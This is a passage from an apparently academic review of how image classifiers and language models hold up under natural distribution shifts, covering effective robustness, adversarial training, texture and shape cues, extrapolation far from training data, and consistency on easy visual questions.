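Comparing raw accuracies on new data can be misleading. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, the second is slightly better on the new data, but only because it started much higher. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy expected from the line for ordinary models. They also measure relative robustness, which is how much a change in training meant to make a model more robust alters its accuracy on the new data. A useful method should improve both measures.

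"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, many of them adversarially trained. On ImageNetV2, the correlation between resistance to attack and effective robustness was −0.05, so a model's resistance to attack is essentially no help in predicting how it copes with newly collected photographs. Resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur was only slightly more informative, with a correlation of 0.24.

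Adversarial training did help with shifts that resemble small perturbations. In two collections of video, Taori and colleagues counted a model as right only if it correctly labelled every frame in a group of neighbouring frames, which look nearly the same to a person. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. But these models are also less accurate on ordinary images, and this loss outweighed the gain. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s on the first collection and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

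The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart. A cartoon of a dog keeps the dog's outline but loses most of its fine texture, so a network that has learned to ignore fine texture should lose less accuracy.

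Frequency explains part of this pattern. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more resistant to corruptions concentrated in high frequencies, such as noise, but less resistant to some concentrated in low frequencies, such as fog. Adversarially trained networks depend more on coarse patterns, which fog disturbs. As in the two-cue example, discouraging one kind of cue makes a network depend more on the others, which helps only if the others are stable.

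Training on more varied data was the only method that helped with several kinds of natural shift, but the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, but another trained on 300 million images had −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, effective robustness did not change with the number of images. More data of the same kind makes a model more accurate without making it less dependent on cues specific to that dataset.

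### Texture and shape

The success on ImageNet-R suggests that ordinary networks depend on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images that combine the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two classes, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which make texture useless as a cue, mostly chose the shape and classified many kinds of corrupted images more accurately.

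A conflict between two cues shows which one a network follows, but not how much it depends on each. In the two-cue example, if the unstable cue reversed at full strength (c = −2), the classifier with equal weights would follow it in about three-quarters of cases because that cue is stronger in the images. Repainting an image can similarly make its texture vivid while leaving its outline faint.

In 2025, Burgert and colleagues avoided this problem in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture* by suppressing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite images relied more on texture.

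The later experiment is better evidence about what a network needs to classify ordinary images, but the earlier one is still relevant to shifts in which two cues conflict. Neither supports a general rule that networks learn texture and people learn shape. The differences between fields suggest that which cues a network uses depends heavily on the cues available in its training images.

### Far from the training data

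Cues can also disappear. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts towards a constant, which is close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For instance, if 70% of the training examples belong to class A, the network's probability for class A drifts towards 70%. They trace this to the network's internal features, which respond more weakly to unfamiliar inputs, so the output depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds.

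A model that always gives the same answer can still score well. In the example, the model's most likely answer is always A, so its accuracy is 90% if 90% of the new data belongs to A, and 20% if only 20% does. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a version of this for tabular foundation models, which classify rows of a table. Far from the data, their accuracy approaches the probability that a constant answer matches the label.

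In one of its examples, a dataset of forest types, the constant answer was a poor match after a shift to unfamiliar elevations, where subalpine species dominate. In another, a dataset of incomes, the shift was to women, fewer of whom had high incomes in those data, so always answering "low income" was more accurate than the model's ordinary predictions. Accuracy that holds up after a shift is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a stable cue, unless the class proportions have also stayed the same.

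Predictions can drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, perhaps because inputs that nobody has optimised weaken a network's features. By contrast, networks often label adversarial examples wrongly with high confidence because an attacker chooses changes that strengthen the features of the wrong class. Salvatore and colleagues found images confidently classified as "cat" close to almost any noise image, but they had to search for them. Off-manifold directions can therefore produce confident errors, but such errors need not be typical of unfamiliar data.

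### Consistency on easy questions

Nobody outside the companies that train today's leading language models can say exactly which questions are unlike the training data. But researchers can check whether a model still succeeds when a question changes slightly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading companies several times on each question.

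The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Each also succeeded at least once in every group, so none lacked the basic ability. But they averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

Part of the fall from about 97% to 86% would be expected even if errors occurred at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then give four right answers in a row only 88.5% of the time. The lower score therefore does not prove that the models depend on unstable cues, though it does show that average accuracy on single tries is a poor guide for anyone who needs a model to be right every time.

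Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in at least one of four tries, so the scores do not measure performance on easy questions in general. A similar filter produced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A test built from one model's mistakes can therefore be very hard for similar models but not for later ones.

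Errors may be concentrated in vision because models learned less from images than from text, or because fine visual detail does not reach the part of the model that reasons. This concentration therefore does not support any one account of fragility. Changing one visual cue at a time, as Burgert and colleagues did, would test the accounts better.

### Predictions and results

None of the accounts predicts how much accuracy a model will lose until someone has measured accuracy, or at least agreement between models, on some new data. They do better at predicting which kinds of shift will be harmful. The account based on compression inside the network is the least informative here. Stevinson and colleagues' networks kept about 87% of their ordinary accuracy on corrupted images whether they had two or ten dimensions to represent ten classes. If overlapping features made networks vulnerable to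 natural change, the networks with ten dimensions should have lost less accuracy, because their features overlap less.

| Account | Prediction for shifts without an attacker | Results |
|---|---|---|
| High dimension | A shift in a random direction does much less harm than an attack of the same size | Fits the straight lines of Miller and colleagues; fails when a shift consistently changes a cue that models use |
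| Few dimensions in the data | Models differ most when new data vary in directions the old data did not | Supported by the weak line under uniform noise; far from the data, outputs often drift towards a constant |
| Predictive but non-robust features | Adversarial training helps when the shift disturbs fragile cues | Supported for ImageNet-R and high-frequency corruptions; partly for video frames; not for ImageNetV2 |
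| Simple regularities | Models share a simple cue and fail together when it changes | Possible in principle and seen with planted cues; on tissue slides, equally accurate models differ widely |
| Compression inside the network | Overlapping features make natural changes more harmful | No sign of this in the small vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues |
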